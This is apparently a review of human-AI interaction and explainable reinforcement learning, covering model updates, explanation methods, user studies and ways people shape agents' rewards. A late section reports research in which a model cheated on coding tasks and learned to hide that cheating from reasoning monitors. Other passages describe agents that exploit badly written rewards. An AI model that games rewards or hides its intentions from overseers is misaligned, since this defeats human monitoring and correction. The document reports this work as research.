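Traditional interface design aims for consistency, so that the same action always has the same effect. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that AI systems often break this principle because they change as they learn and react to differences that users don't notice. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines. Then 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines by looking for places where 20 products applied or violated each one. This test helps show that the guidelines are clear and relevant, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions with products that follow them.

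The researchers dropped "build trust" from their list early on because it was too vague to design for. The guidelines are more specific, beginning with the system's limits. Designers should make clear what the system can do and how often it may make mistakes. Practitioners accepted as a clear application a music service that introduced songs with "we think you'll like". This is enough for a song, which the listener can skip. The farmer in the earlier example needs more than a hedging phrase, because she has to know that her adviser is wrong in about two out of three weeks after heavy rain.

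Another guideline is to make it easy for users to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. For example, a voice assistant can let users tap a reminder to change it. An RL agent is harder to correct. If the farmer changes "fertilise" to "wait", she may have overridden one week's advice, or given the agent feedback that will alter its advice in other weeks and other fields. A further guideline covers this problem: designers should convey how a user's actions will affect the system's later behaviour. Corrections also take the farmer time, and she cannot remove fertiliser once it is in the soil.

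For systems that change over time, the guidelines recommend cautious updates that limit disruption, and a notice when capabilities change. One music service limited disruption by refreshing only the songs below the user's selection and keeping the list above it constant. The researchers also considered a guideline about exploring in moderation, but removed it after finding few or no applications in the 13 products they inspected. That guideline matters more for RL, because an agent that is still learning sometimes has to try an action whose value it is unsure of. For example, it could leave a strip of maize unfertilised to find out what happens, which looks like a mistake to a farmer who doesn't know about the experiment.

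### When a better model makes a worse team

The guidelines tell designers both to learn from users' behaviour and to adapt cautiously. Microsoft (2019) acknowledges in its card deck of the guidelines that designers will sometimes have to trade one off against another. The trade-off between adaptation and predictability is especially awkward because the user is learning too. Suppose the adviser always recommends fertilising three days too late. The farmer notices and starts to fertilise three days before the recommended date. The adviser learns from her behaviour and moves its recommendation three days earlier. Both adjustments are sensible, but if she keeps her old habit, she now fertilises three days too early.

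Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team of person and AI perform worse. The farmer's case shows how this can happen. She follows her adviser in ordinary weeks and decides for herself after heavy rain, when she is right 15 times out of 25. The table adds two invented updates to the adviser and assumes that she keeps to this routine.

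| Adviser | Right in ordinary weeks (of 75) | Right in wet weeks (of 25) | Adviser alone | Farmer and adviser together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 72 | 8 | 80 | 87 |
| Update A | 64 | 21 | 85 | 79 |
| Update B | 72 | 11 | 83 | 87 |

Update A improves the adviser more than update B, but the team makes eight fewer good decisions with it. The old adviser made most of its mistakes in weeks when the farmer already knew to ignore it. Update A fixes many of those mistakes but adds new ones in weeks when she has learned to stop checking its advice. Even if she discovers the change and follows every recommendation from then on, she will make 85 good decisions, fewer than before the update. Update B does no harm because it adds no errors in ordinary weeks.

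Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible when it fits the user's earlier experience of the system. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing new errors during retraining, where a new error is a mistake on a case the old model got right. Developers can then choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. The method suits classification, where each case has one answer. An RL agent's action also changes the situations it meets later, so counting new errors in old situations would miss part of what an update changes.

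### Showing people what an update did

Another approach is to show users the change and let them refuse it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with an RL agent in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares. The agent earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step it took. Participants learned these scores and played a few rounds. They then watched the agent and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The software searched a small set of already trained policies for the one that best matched their corrections and offered it as an update. Each participant went through this five times.

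The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They assigned them to four groups:

- The control group (69 people) received a notice that the agent had changed, and the software adopted every update automatically.
- The same-board group (62) watched the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback.
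- The random-board group (76) watched both policies on a randomly chosen board.
- The salient-contrast group (73) watched them on the board where their scores differed most.

All participants who could choose knew that an update might make the agent worse, and the display mattered most when an update did. Judged by average performance over 18 boards, the salient-contrast group chose correctly in 72.7 per cent of harmful updates and the same-board group in 42.0 per cent, which is below chance. The same-board group was better at judging improvements on the board it had seen (89.8 against 77.7 per cent). Its members had good evidence about one board and apparently assumed it applied to others.

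The salient-contrast group also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. Solomon and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but some can be calculated from their test statistics and group sizes. A randomly chosen member of the salient-contrast group had about a 75 per cent chance of finishing with a better agent than a member of the control group, and about a 59 per cent chance against a member of the random-board group, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The difference from the control group is partly due to the study's design, because the control group could not reject anything and about a third of its updates did not help.

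At the end, participants could earn a bonus either by playing a round themselves or by letting the agent play. The salient-contrast group chose the agent more often than the random-board group, by about 16 percentage points. Its leads over the same-board group (about 13 points) and the control group (about 12 points) could be due to chance. More delegation is not necessarily better, since participants on average rated the agent as less skilled than themselves. It is more telling that the salient-contrast group was the only one in which people who delegated had better agents than those who did not.

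A satisfaction questionnaire would have missed nearly all of this, because overall satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw demonstrations. The same-board group agreed more strongly than the others that the display had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, although they let most of the harmful updates through.

The method would be harder to use outside the laboratory, because the software found the most revealing board with the exact scoring rule by which the researchers judged the policies. A deployed system with such a precise measure of what its user wanted could reject harmful updates by itself. A farm adviser would have to use a substitute, such as picking the weeks in which the two policies' recommendations differ most, and those weeks may be unrepresentative. An update that did slightly better in every normal week but badly in one rare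 flood would look terrible. The p-values may also overstate certainty, because the researchers appear to have counted each choice as a separate observation, although each person made several.

### Does an adaptive partner help?

Xiao and colleagues expect a system to be more usable when it adapts to the person it works with. To test this, researchers would have to compare an adaptive agent with a fixed one of similar skill. Otherwise, people may prefer the adaptive agent just because it is better at the task. Researchers would also need to measure results and effort, in addition to how much people like the agent. The test would have to include the period when the agent's behaviour is changing, because adaptation is most likely to confuse people then.

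Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, studied how a person interacts with an agent that is still learning. A participant in virtual reality collected heat by standing in a warm spot and had to step away before a cold wind blew. An RL agent learned to predict the wind and warned him by vibrating a hand controller. It started from scratch in each five-minute trial. When the wind came at fixed intervals, one version of the agent gave useful warnings after two gusts, while another needed six or seven.

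The participant usually waited for the faster learner's warning but tended to leave before the slower learner's warning came. When the intervals were fixed, he ignored the slower learner's signal throughout and relied on his own timing, even though that learner's representation of time eventually allowed more accurate predictions. He spent less time in the wind with either agent than alone, but did not score significantly more points.

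The experiment had only one participant, a member of the research team, because the pandemic prevented the researchers from recruiting anyone else. They draw no firm conclusion from it. The agents also adapted to the wind, not to the participant, so the result doesn't show whether adapting to individual users helps. It does suggest that an agent that learns during use makes its worst mistakes while users are forming their first opinion of it, and that they may stop listening to it before it improves. Larger studies should look for this problem.

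## When does a person understand a learned policy?

A person could claim to understand a learned policy because they can predict what it will do or because they can inspect its parameters, but only the ability to predict would let them anticipate a bad recommendation. For example, after three seasons with an advisory app, a farmer may be able to guess most of its recommendations without knowing anything about the neural network behind them. Her son, a programmer, may have all of the network's parameters on his laptop and still not know what the app will recommend after a flood.

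### What counts as understanding

Transparency is access to the facts about a system, such as its code, training data and network weights. Interpretability means that a person can read the policy and work out the action by hand, as with a short list of rules. An explanation is an account that a person or program produces to make a decision clear, and it may be wrong. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do. The son's copy of the network is transparent but not interpretable.

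Predictability is the easiest of these to test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes it as whether users, given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E of the policy for that state, can pick the agent's action π(s) from a set of possible actions. Researchers can also ask users to predict the agent's next several actions, or the action it rates worst. An explanation that names the next action would give the answer away, so the paper suggests asking about the agent's goal or sub-goal instead.

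For safety, people also need to foresee failures. The farmer may correctly predict that the app will tell her to wait after heavy rain without realising that waiting is the mistake. A better test would ask her to predict, in new situations, both what the agent will do and whether the outcome will be bad. *xSRL* (2024) comes close to this in its user studies, which picked the states with the highest estimated risk and asked participants what the agent would do, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

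Here too, an average can hide poor predictions in the cases that matter. A farmer who correctly predicts the app's advice in 74 of 75 ordinary weeks but only 6 of 25 wet ones scores 80 per cent overall, even though her predictions for wet weeks are less accurate than coin tosses would be.

The test shouldn't require perfect prediction either. If a person could predict every recommendation from an adviser more capable than she is, she would no longer need it. But she can reasonably hope to predict its behaviour in broad terms and to recognise the conditions in which it tends to fail.

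### Why a policy is harder to explain than a prediction

A program that finds blight in photographs of leaves makes one prediction at a time. An expert can check each one, and an explanation can point to the spots on the leaf. In RL, by contrast, the feedback evaluates a decision without indicating whether it was correct, and each action affects the states that follow (Li, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*).

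Li's example is a small network of roads from S to T. The nearest neighbour of S is A, but the shortest route to T runs through C and F. An agent that has learned the shortest route therefore starts on a longer road than the one to A, which looks like an error. A description of S alone cannot explain this choice, because it depends on the roads further along the route. Likewise, a farm adviser's recommendation to wait may make sense only as part of a plan for the next month.

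Exploration also makes a policy harder to understand. When an agent explores by picking an action at random, a random number determines the choice, so an explanation that cited soil moisture would be false even if it sounded sensible.

### The range of methods

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts 49 papers by the part of the agent that each method explains. Feature importance methods identify what in the current state affected an action. A second group covers the learning process and the Markov decision process, which formally describes the environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards. These methods explain an action by what the agent experienced in training, what it expects to happen or what earns it reward. Policy-level methods describe the agent's behaviour over a long period.

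The categories of explanation overlap. Milani and colleagues place decision trees under feature importance, while *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later survey with the same title as theirs, places them among policy-level methods. Both choices are defensible, because one path through a tree explains a single action and the whole tree describes the policy.

### Saliency maps

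A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input in which the brightest areas influenced its decision most. One common way to make it is to blur a small patch of the input image, run the policy again and measure how much its output changes. The software repeats this for every patch and makes a patch brighter the more the output changed.

The map shows which inputs the agent is sensitive to, but not in which direction. If the farm adviser's map highlights the soil moisture reading, the farmer still can't tell whether wet soil counts for or against fertilising, so she will come up with her own explanation. Milani and colleagues found that, for most claims about saliency in the papers they surveyed, researchers had likewise invented an explanation after looking at the map or used the map to support one they already had.

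### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a tree for the farm adviser, the first question might be whether more than 40 mm of rain fell last week. If so, the action is to recommend waiting. Otherwise, the next question might be whether soil nitrogen is low, with fertilising recommended only if it is.

Developers distil a decision tree from a neural network by running the trained agent and recording the states it encounters and the actions it takes. A standard algorithm then looks for the question that best separates the "fertilise" states from the "wait" states, and repeats the search within each branch. VIPER, one of the methods Milani and colleagues describe, prioritises states where the worst action would lose the agent the most reward.

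The decision tree is readable, but it is a copy of the network, which still makes the decisions. Suppose the tree agrees with the network in 97 of 100 weeks. If five of the 100 weeks have floods and all three disagreements occur in them, the tree is wrong about the network in three of the five. The tree may also be wrong in situations that the developers never recorded.

Developers can avoid this problem by training a tree as the policy itself. The explanation is then exact, because the tree chooses the actions. But it is hard to train a tree that performs well and is small enough to read. One approach trains a "soft" tree, which gives gradual answers instead of yes or no, and then converts it to an ordinary tree, but the conversion reduces performance somewhat.

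### Reward decomposition

A Q-value combines everything an agent cares about in one number. Reward decomposition splits it into parts that mean something to people. The designer first divides the reward into types, such as safety, time and comfort, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c. The total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Take an invented self-driving car behind a slow lorry, which can overtake or stay where it is.

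| Action | Safety | Time | Comfort | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | −12 | 30 | −4 | 14 |
| Stay behind | −3 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Difference | −9 | 18 | −6 | 3 |

The totals show only that the car scores overtaking 3 points higher. The bottom row breaks this difference down into an expected gain of 18 points in time and expected losses of 9 in safety and 6 in comfort. A passenger who would never accept that trade-off can then object to it specifically.

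A real agent may have ten or more types of reward, which is too many to take in at a glance. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore propose a "minimal sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In the example, the disadvantages add up to 15 and the time saved is worth 18, so time alone is enough. A matching rule selects the disadvantages that make every listed advantage necessary, which here is only the largest, safety. The passenger learns that the car overtakes to save time despite a loss of safety. The explanation omits comfort, although the car would have stayed behind if overtaking had reduced comfort by 10 points instead of 6.

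The numbers also depend on how the developer scored each type. The same bar on a passenger's screen, showing a loss of 9 safety points, could mean an extra crash risk of 0.9 per cent if a crash counts as −1,000, or 9 per cent if it counts as −100.

The parts can be wrong even when their sum leads to good decisions, and Juozapaitis and colleagues trace this to the learning method. One method they tested trains each part as if that part alone would determine all later actions. In their small grid world, an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The part that tracked gold was learned as if the agent could still go and fetch some, and the part that tracked treasure was learned as if the treasure would still be there afterwards.

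Another method, a version of the SARSA algorithm, learns the values of the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random actions. If the car in the example sometimes swerved at random during training, its safety values would include the crashes those swerves caused, even though it no longer swerves in use. Less exploration would not solve this, because the explanation requires accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those by trying them.

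Juozapaitis and colleagues' solution is to update every part using the next action that is best overall:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in the next state s′

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received. The parts provably converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a simple network came very close to the true values in the grid world, where those values could be calculated.

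### What people learned from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, predicting which object it would attack before seeing each decision. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, every participant described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

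Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group. Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed what the researchers called the agent's paranoia. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, although it never appeared to attack a friendly object if it had any other option. It predicted these penalties because it was trained with SARSA, so its value estimates included the effects of random attacks made during training.

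The bars revealed a real fault in those estimates, which would help a developer, but a player who read the bars as a forecast would have expected friendly fire that never happened. Prediction accuracy varied a great deal from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved as the session went on.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

People often ask why an agent did one thing rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. For example, a farming app would have recommended fertilising if 20 mm less rain had fallen.

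In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues describe PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers three kinds of question using a decision tree that copies the agent's policy. For "Why?", it shows the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the chosen action. For "Why not?", it searches for the most similar state in which the agent would take the alternative action, and shows the conditions for both. For "When?", it finds the three paths to an action that cover the most states.

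Users can easily compare these answers with what they know. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists direct insight into how inputs affect outputs as the main strength of counterfactuals. Their main weakness is that users of a complex model may need many queries to learn how it behaves overall. The answers also depend on which states the software treats as similar. PolicyExplainer measures straight-line distance between the numbers that describe two states, so recording rainfall in centimetres instead of millimetres could change which state counts as nearest.

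A causal explanation adds a model of how actions produce their effects. For the farm, a diagram might link fertiliser to soil nitrogen, nitrogen to growth, and growth to income. To explain "fertilise", the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. A causal explanation suits delayed effects better than a saliency map because it includes the steps between May and September.

But somebody has to supply or learn the diagram, and an accurate diagram of the farm explains why fertilising is a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. The network could have learned a coincidence in its training data that leads to the same choice. Milani and colleagues also warn against describing a correlation as a cause, since users will then believe they know what would happen if they intervened.

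### Summaries of telling moments

Nobody has time to watch an agent act for a thousand hours, so some methods pick out a few revealing clips. A common measure of a state's importance is the gap between the best and the worst action available:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In an ordinary week, fertilising is worth 41 and waiting is worth 36, so the importance is 5. In a flooded field, waiting is worth 30 and fertilising is worth −50, so the importance is 80. The software chooses the states with the highest importance, leaves out near-duplicates, and shows what the agent did around each one. Solomon and colleagues used a related idea to show people what an update had changed.

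Such summaries concentrate on emergencies, which is useful for safety, but they show little about normal behaviour or how the moments fit into a plan. More dangerously, the agent's own Q-values determine which situations count as important, so the summary will leave out a flood if the agent wrongly estimates that nothing is at stake. An evaluator should add situations chosen by someone who knows the field.

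### Do explanations help people predict?

Only 12 of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues surveyed included a user study. They add that researchers need to test whether an explanation is useful as well as ask people whether they believe it is.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it tried to die quickly. The researchers showed 100 online participants a moment from the game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each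 of four kinds of explanation, and random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The forecast mainly helped participants identify the agent that was trying to die, which they could recognise because only that agent expected negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) had found in an earlier experiment that people could match saliency maps to the game scenes they came from, which is evidently easier than inferring the agent's goal.

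Participants' ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation was a sentence naming the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. That sentence would have given a perfect score on a test of the next action, so the ranking of methods depends on the question participants are asked. Surprisingly, though, the video, which only shows more behaviour, beat three methods that analyse the agent's decisions.

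*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared four ways of presenting the same policy for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway: a decision tree, a plain text version, a simplified text and a short program. The 231 participants, recruited online, each received one format. They watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next moves, first without the explanation and then with it. The possible answers included keeping the same speed and crashing into the car ahead.

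People who saw the tree predicted best, with an estimated 1.3 more correct answers out of four than those who saw the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree. A company that chose the format by surveying users would have picked the one that left them worse at predicting what a car would do. Text fell further behind the tree and the program among participants with more computer science experience, so a format that suits engineers may not suit their customers. No format had a significant effect on trust.

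Half the participants first watched the car crash and the other half first watched it reach the finish line, although the policy was the same. Those who saw the crash first had a worse attitude to the car, but their predictions were no worse. The researchers took the policy from a set of hand-written decision trees, and it was only three questions deep. The results therefore show how well people read a small, exact tree, but a policy learned by a network may not fit into one.

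Mishra and colleagues evaluated PolicyExplainer with ten computer science students, who compared its visual explanations with written ones for the same kinds of decision. The students rated the visual explanations better for understanding, trust and mental effort, and some gave up on the long sentences in the written ones. For "Why?" questions, they took about 40 seconds with the visual explanations and 98 with the written ones, not counting the attempts they abandoned. Three HIV researchers also tried PolicyExplainer on a simulated drug-recommendation task and found it easy to use.

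All the participants interpreted the visual explanations correctly, but they did not have to predict what the agent would do in a new state. The software's tree matched the policy at least 99 per cent of the time, which was possible because the researchers could list every state in these small tasks. One task had 10,368 states, so a 1 per cent error rate would make the explanation wrong in about 100 of them. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the interface increases trust. Whether that increase is justified depends on those states and on whether users notice when the agent's advice is bad.

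### Explanations and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of explanations outside reinforcement learning. People judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of person and AI.

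In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked participants to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, explanations reduced how often participants followed the AI when it was wrong.

The most likely reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A person can trace a suggested route through a maze much faster than she can find one, so the explanation makes mistakes easy to catch. Reasons for an answer to a law school question take effort to verify, and a mixed review contains words that support either verdict, so explanations in these tasks work mostly as arguments for the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found further support for this account when they varied how hard the explanations were to use and how much participants earned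 for being right.

It also fits the results of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays, both with help from an image-recognition system, which was not an RL agent. Heatmaps marked suspicious areas, which these experts could then check for themselves. Performance improved by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists, compared with the same kind of help without heatmaps.

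An RL agent's reasons are often harder to check. If the farm adviser recommends waiting because its rain gauge recorded 60 mm, the farmer can check the gauge, but she can't yet check a forecast that waiting will raise her income. A doctor reading an explained recommendation for a patient with sepsis faces a similar problem. Designers could at least separate observations that a user can verify now from forecasts she has to take on trust.

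### Does written reasoning explain a language model?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use RL to train them to reach better answers this way. A model can write a plausible argument that has little to do with what determined its answer, even though the text looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and comes before the decision. Milani and colleagues gave the same warning about game-playing agents that learned to imitate human explanations.

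Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The share of cases in which it did was often below 20 per cent. RL that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

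Unfaithful reasoning can still help an observer detect misconduct. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a particular kind of behaviour from what the model writes. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning generally revealed more than watching its actions alone, and that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. It also found no substantial loss of monitorability from RL at the training scale studied.

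However, how informative a model's reasoning is depends partly on what developers reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down that it intended to. Strong penalties for reasoning that revealed cheating taught the model to keep cheating without writing about it. Its reasoning looked better but was less informative. A developer who rewarded a farm adviser for giving reasons that farmers find reassuring would run the same risk.

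All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be either more faithful or less faithful. Users and evaluators can run a simple version of the test on whichever model they have by changing one fact in the question, such as last week's rainfall, and checking whether the advice changes and whether the written reasons account for the change. If the advice changes while the reasons stay the same, the reasons left out a fact that affected the advice.

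## How do people shape what an RL agent learns?

People set the goals of today's RL agents by writing the reward. They also decide which actions an agent can take and what information it receives. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) argues that RL always has a human in the loop. People can easily write a reward badly. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but kept hitting special targets along the track because they earned it more reward than finishing did.

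People can also influence an agent after writing the reward. They can judge what it does, show it what to do, share the controls with it or answer its questions.

### Feedback as extra reward

The simplest way to use a person's judgement is to turn it into a number and add it to the reward from the environment:

R = Rₑ + Rₕ

For the farm adviser, Rₑ is income minus costs. If the farmer objects whenever the adviser recommends spreading fertiliser beside the stream, Rₕ is negative for that action. The farmer can therefore teach the adviser something its developer left out of Rₑ.

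She can't comment on every one of the thousands of decisions an agent makes in training. In a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict her feedback from the comments she does make. Xiao and colleagues give the extra reward as:

Rₕ(s, a) = βĤ(s, a)

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the feedback the agent expects for action a in state s, and β is a weight that shrinks during training. Suppose spreading beside the stream earns 2 from the environment, not spreading earns 0, and the agent expects feedback of −5 for spreading. With β at 1, spreading is worth −3 and the agent avoids it. Once β falls to 0.1, spreading is worth 1.5 and the agent goes back to it. Shrinking the weight makes sense if the feedback is a hint that speeds up learning, but it is a mistake if the farmer is expressing a value that the environmental reward lacks.

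The agent also has to work out what the feedback refers to. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that people always respond after the action, and may mean one moment or a whole sequence. If the farmer complains on Friday about Monday's fertiliser, the agent could attribute the complaint to Thursday's irrigation. More natural forms of feedback add ambiguity. In a study by Jeon and colleagues, reviewed by Xiao and colleagues, a robot converted the emotional tone of its trainer's speech into reward and learned faster than with the task reward alone. But a trainer who is angry about something else could presumably teach the robot the wrong lesson.

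### How praise can teach a robot to go in circles

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent, and even well-meant extra rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose a farm robot must carry a crate from the field through a gate to the barn. Delivery earns 10 points, each move takes one time step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The farmer also gives the robot 3 points every time it reaches the gate.

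- If it delivers the crate, it earns 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.
- If it walks back and forth between the field and the gate forever, it earns 3 + 0.9² × 3 + 0.9⁴ × 3 + …, which comes to about 15.8.

An agent that maximises reward will therefore never deliver the crate. A farmer watching it would soon stop praising it, but an agent that had learned to predict her praise might keep expecting praise for a while.

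Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the gate has a potential of 3 and the field and barn have a potential of 0, reaching the gate from the field now earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and going back to the field loses 3. The return trip happens one step later, so its discounted loss is 2.7 and the loop earns nothing overall. Continuing to the barn instead earns 10 − 3 = 7, or 6.3 after discounting. Adding the first 2.7 gives 9, the same as delivery was worth before the farmer added praise.

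The same cancellation happens on every route, because the robot gains each state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving. Only the starting state's potential remains, provided the final state's potential is 0. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The robot still benefits, because it gets useful information at the gate before it has found the barn.

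Because potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, it can't correct a reward that ignores the stream. A designer has to decide whether the farmer's feedback should help the agent reach a goal that is already right or change the goal. Her feedback should be able to alter the best policy only if it is meant to change the goal, and then somebody has to check for loops the agent could repeat to collect reward.

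### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a score. In preference learning, the agent shows a person two short stretches of behaviour, or two plans, and asks which is better. A reward model then learns to predict the answers. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

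R(A) is the total reward the model assigns to plan A. Suppose the model first gives plan A a total of 1 and plan B a total of 2. It then predicts that the farmer will choose A with a probability of 27 per cent. If she chooses A, training adjusts the model to make that choice more likely. After many such comparisons, the totals might be 3 for A and 1 for B, which would raise the predicted probability to 88 per cent. The agent then trains on the model's rewards as if they came from the environment.

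Only the difference between the totals matters in this formula. Totals of 103 and 101 give the same 88 per cent, so her answers show which plan she prefers but not whether she finds either acceptable. If both plans pollute the stream, she can only choose the one that pollutes it less. Xiao and colleagues describe a related finding by Knox and colleagues, that agents can treat how much better an action is than the alternatives as if it were how desirable the action is in itself. This can make an agent favour actions that are only better than the alternatives.

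Comparisons are fairly easy to provide, and Taylor thinks laypeople can give both comparisons and simple positive or negative feedback. Comparisons help less with understandability, because the reward model learned from them is usually a neural network too, and the farmer can't read her priorities in its weights.

### Teachers who make mistakes

The formula allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts that the farmer will sometimes choose the plan with the lower total. Real people are unreliable in other ways too. Xiao and colleagues describe a benchmark that Lee and colleagues built with simulated teachers that answer inconsistently, look only at the short term, make occasional mistakes or skip questions. The best algorithms at the time did well with perfectly rational teachers but significantly worse when the feedback was noisy or biased.

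Noise and bias affect the model's estimates differently. Suppose two plans have true totals of 3 and 1, but the farmer presses the wrong button in a random 10 per cent of comparisons. She will then choose the better plan about 80 per cent of the time instead of 88, and the model will estimate the difference between the totals as 1.4 instead of 2. It will still rank the plans correctly, and more answers will make the ranking more certain.

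A short-sighted teacher is a worse problem. Fertilising looks like a pure cost in the first month, so a farmer who judges plans by that month alone will consistently prefer waiting. The model will learn that waiting is better, and more of her answers will only strengthen the error. Developers could also show her the harvest, but then they need a good forecast of it. A teacher can also be biased towards whatever pleases her, and the agent may then learn to flatter.

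### Learning by copying

When the farmer gives an action a low score, the agent still has to find a better one by trial and error. A demonstration supplies the better action directly. In behavioural cloning, the simplest method, developers record the states a skilled person encounters and the actions she takes. They then train a policy π to make the total squared difference between its actions and hers as small as possible:

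minimise Σ ‖π(s) − a‖²

This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward, but it assumes that the same state calls for the same action. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that even experts act partly on their memory of what came before, so they may behave differently when they meet the same state twice. If a tractor driver steers 20 degrees left around a tree half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, the policy with the smallest squared error averages the two and steers straight into the tree.

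Small mistakes are also a problem for cloning, because each one changes what the agent encounters next. Suppose a cloned policy steers wrongly in 1 per cent of the situations that the driver demonstrated. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would steer wrongly about once in 100 steps. But the driver never left the track, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back onto it. If the policy steers wrongly at every step after its first mistake, it will average 37 wrong steps in 100 and 114 in 200. This is the worst case, since a policy can recover from some errors, but it explains why a clone with an excellent score on recorded data can fail on a long drive.

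DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects training examples from the situations the learner gets into. The learner drives a vehicle, an expert labels each situation with the correct action, and the developers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset. The expert chooses these actions without full control of the vehicle. According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), this can be unsafe and probably makes the labels worse, because the vehicle doesn't respond as the expert expects.

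HG-DAgger lets the expert take over completely:

1. The developers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert thinks the car is getting into danger, she takes control and drives back to safety.
4. The software records what she does during the recovery and adds it to the dataset.
5. The developers retrain the policy and let it drive again.

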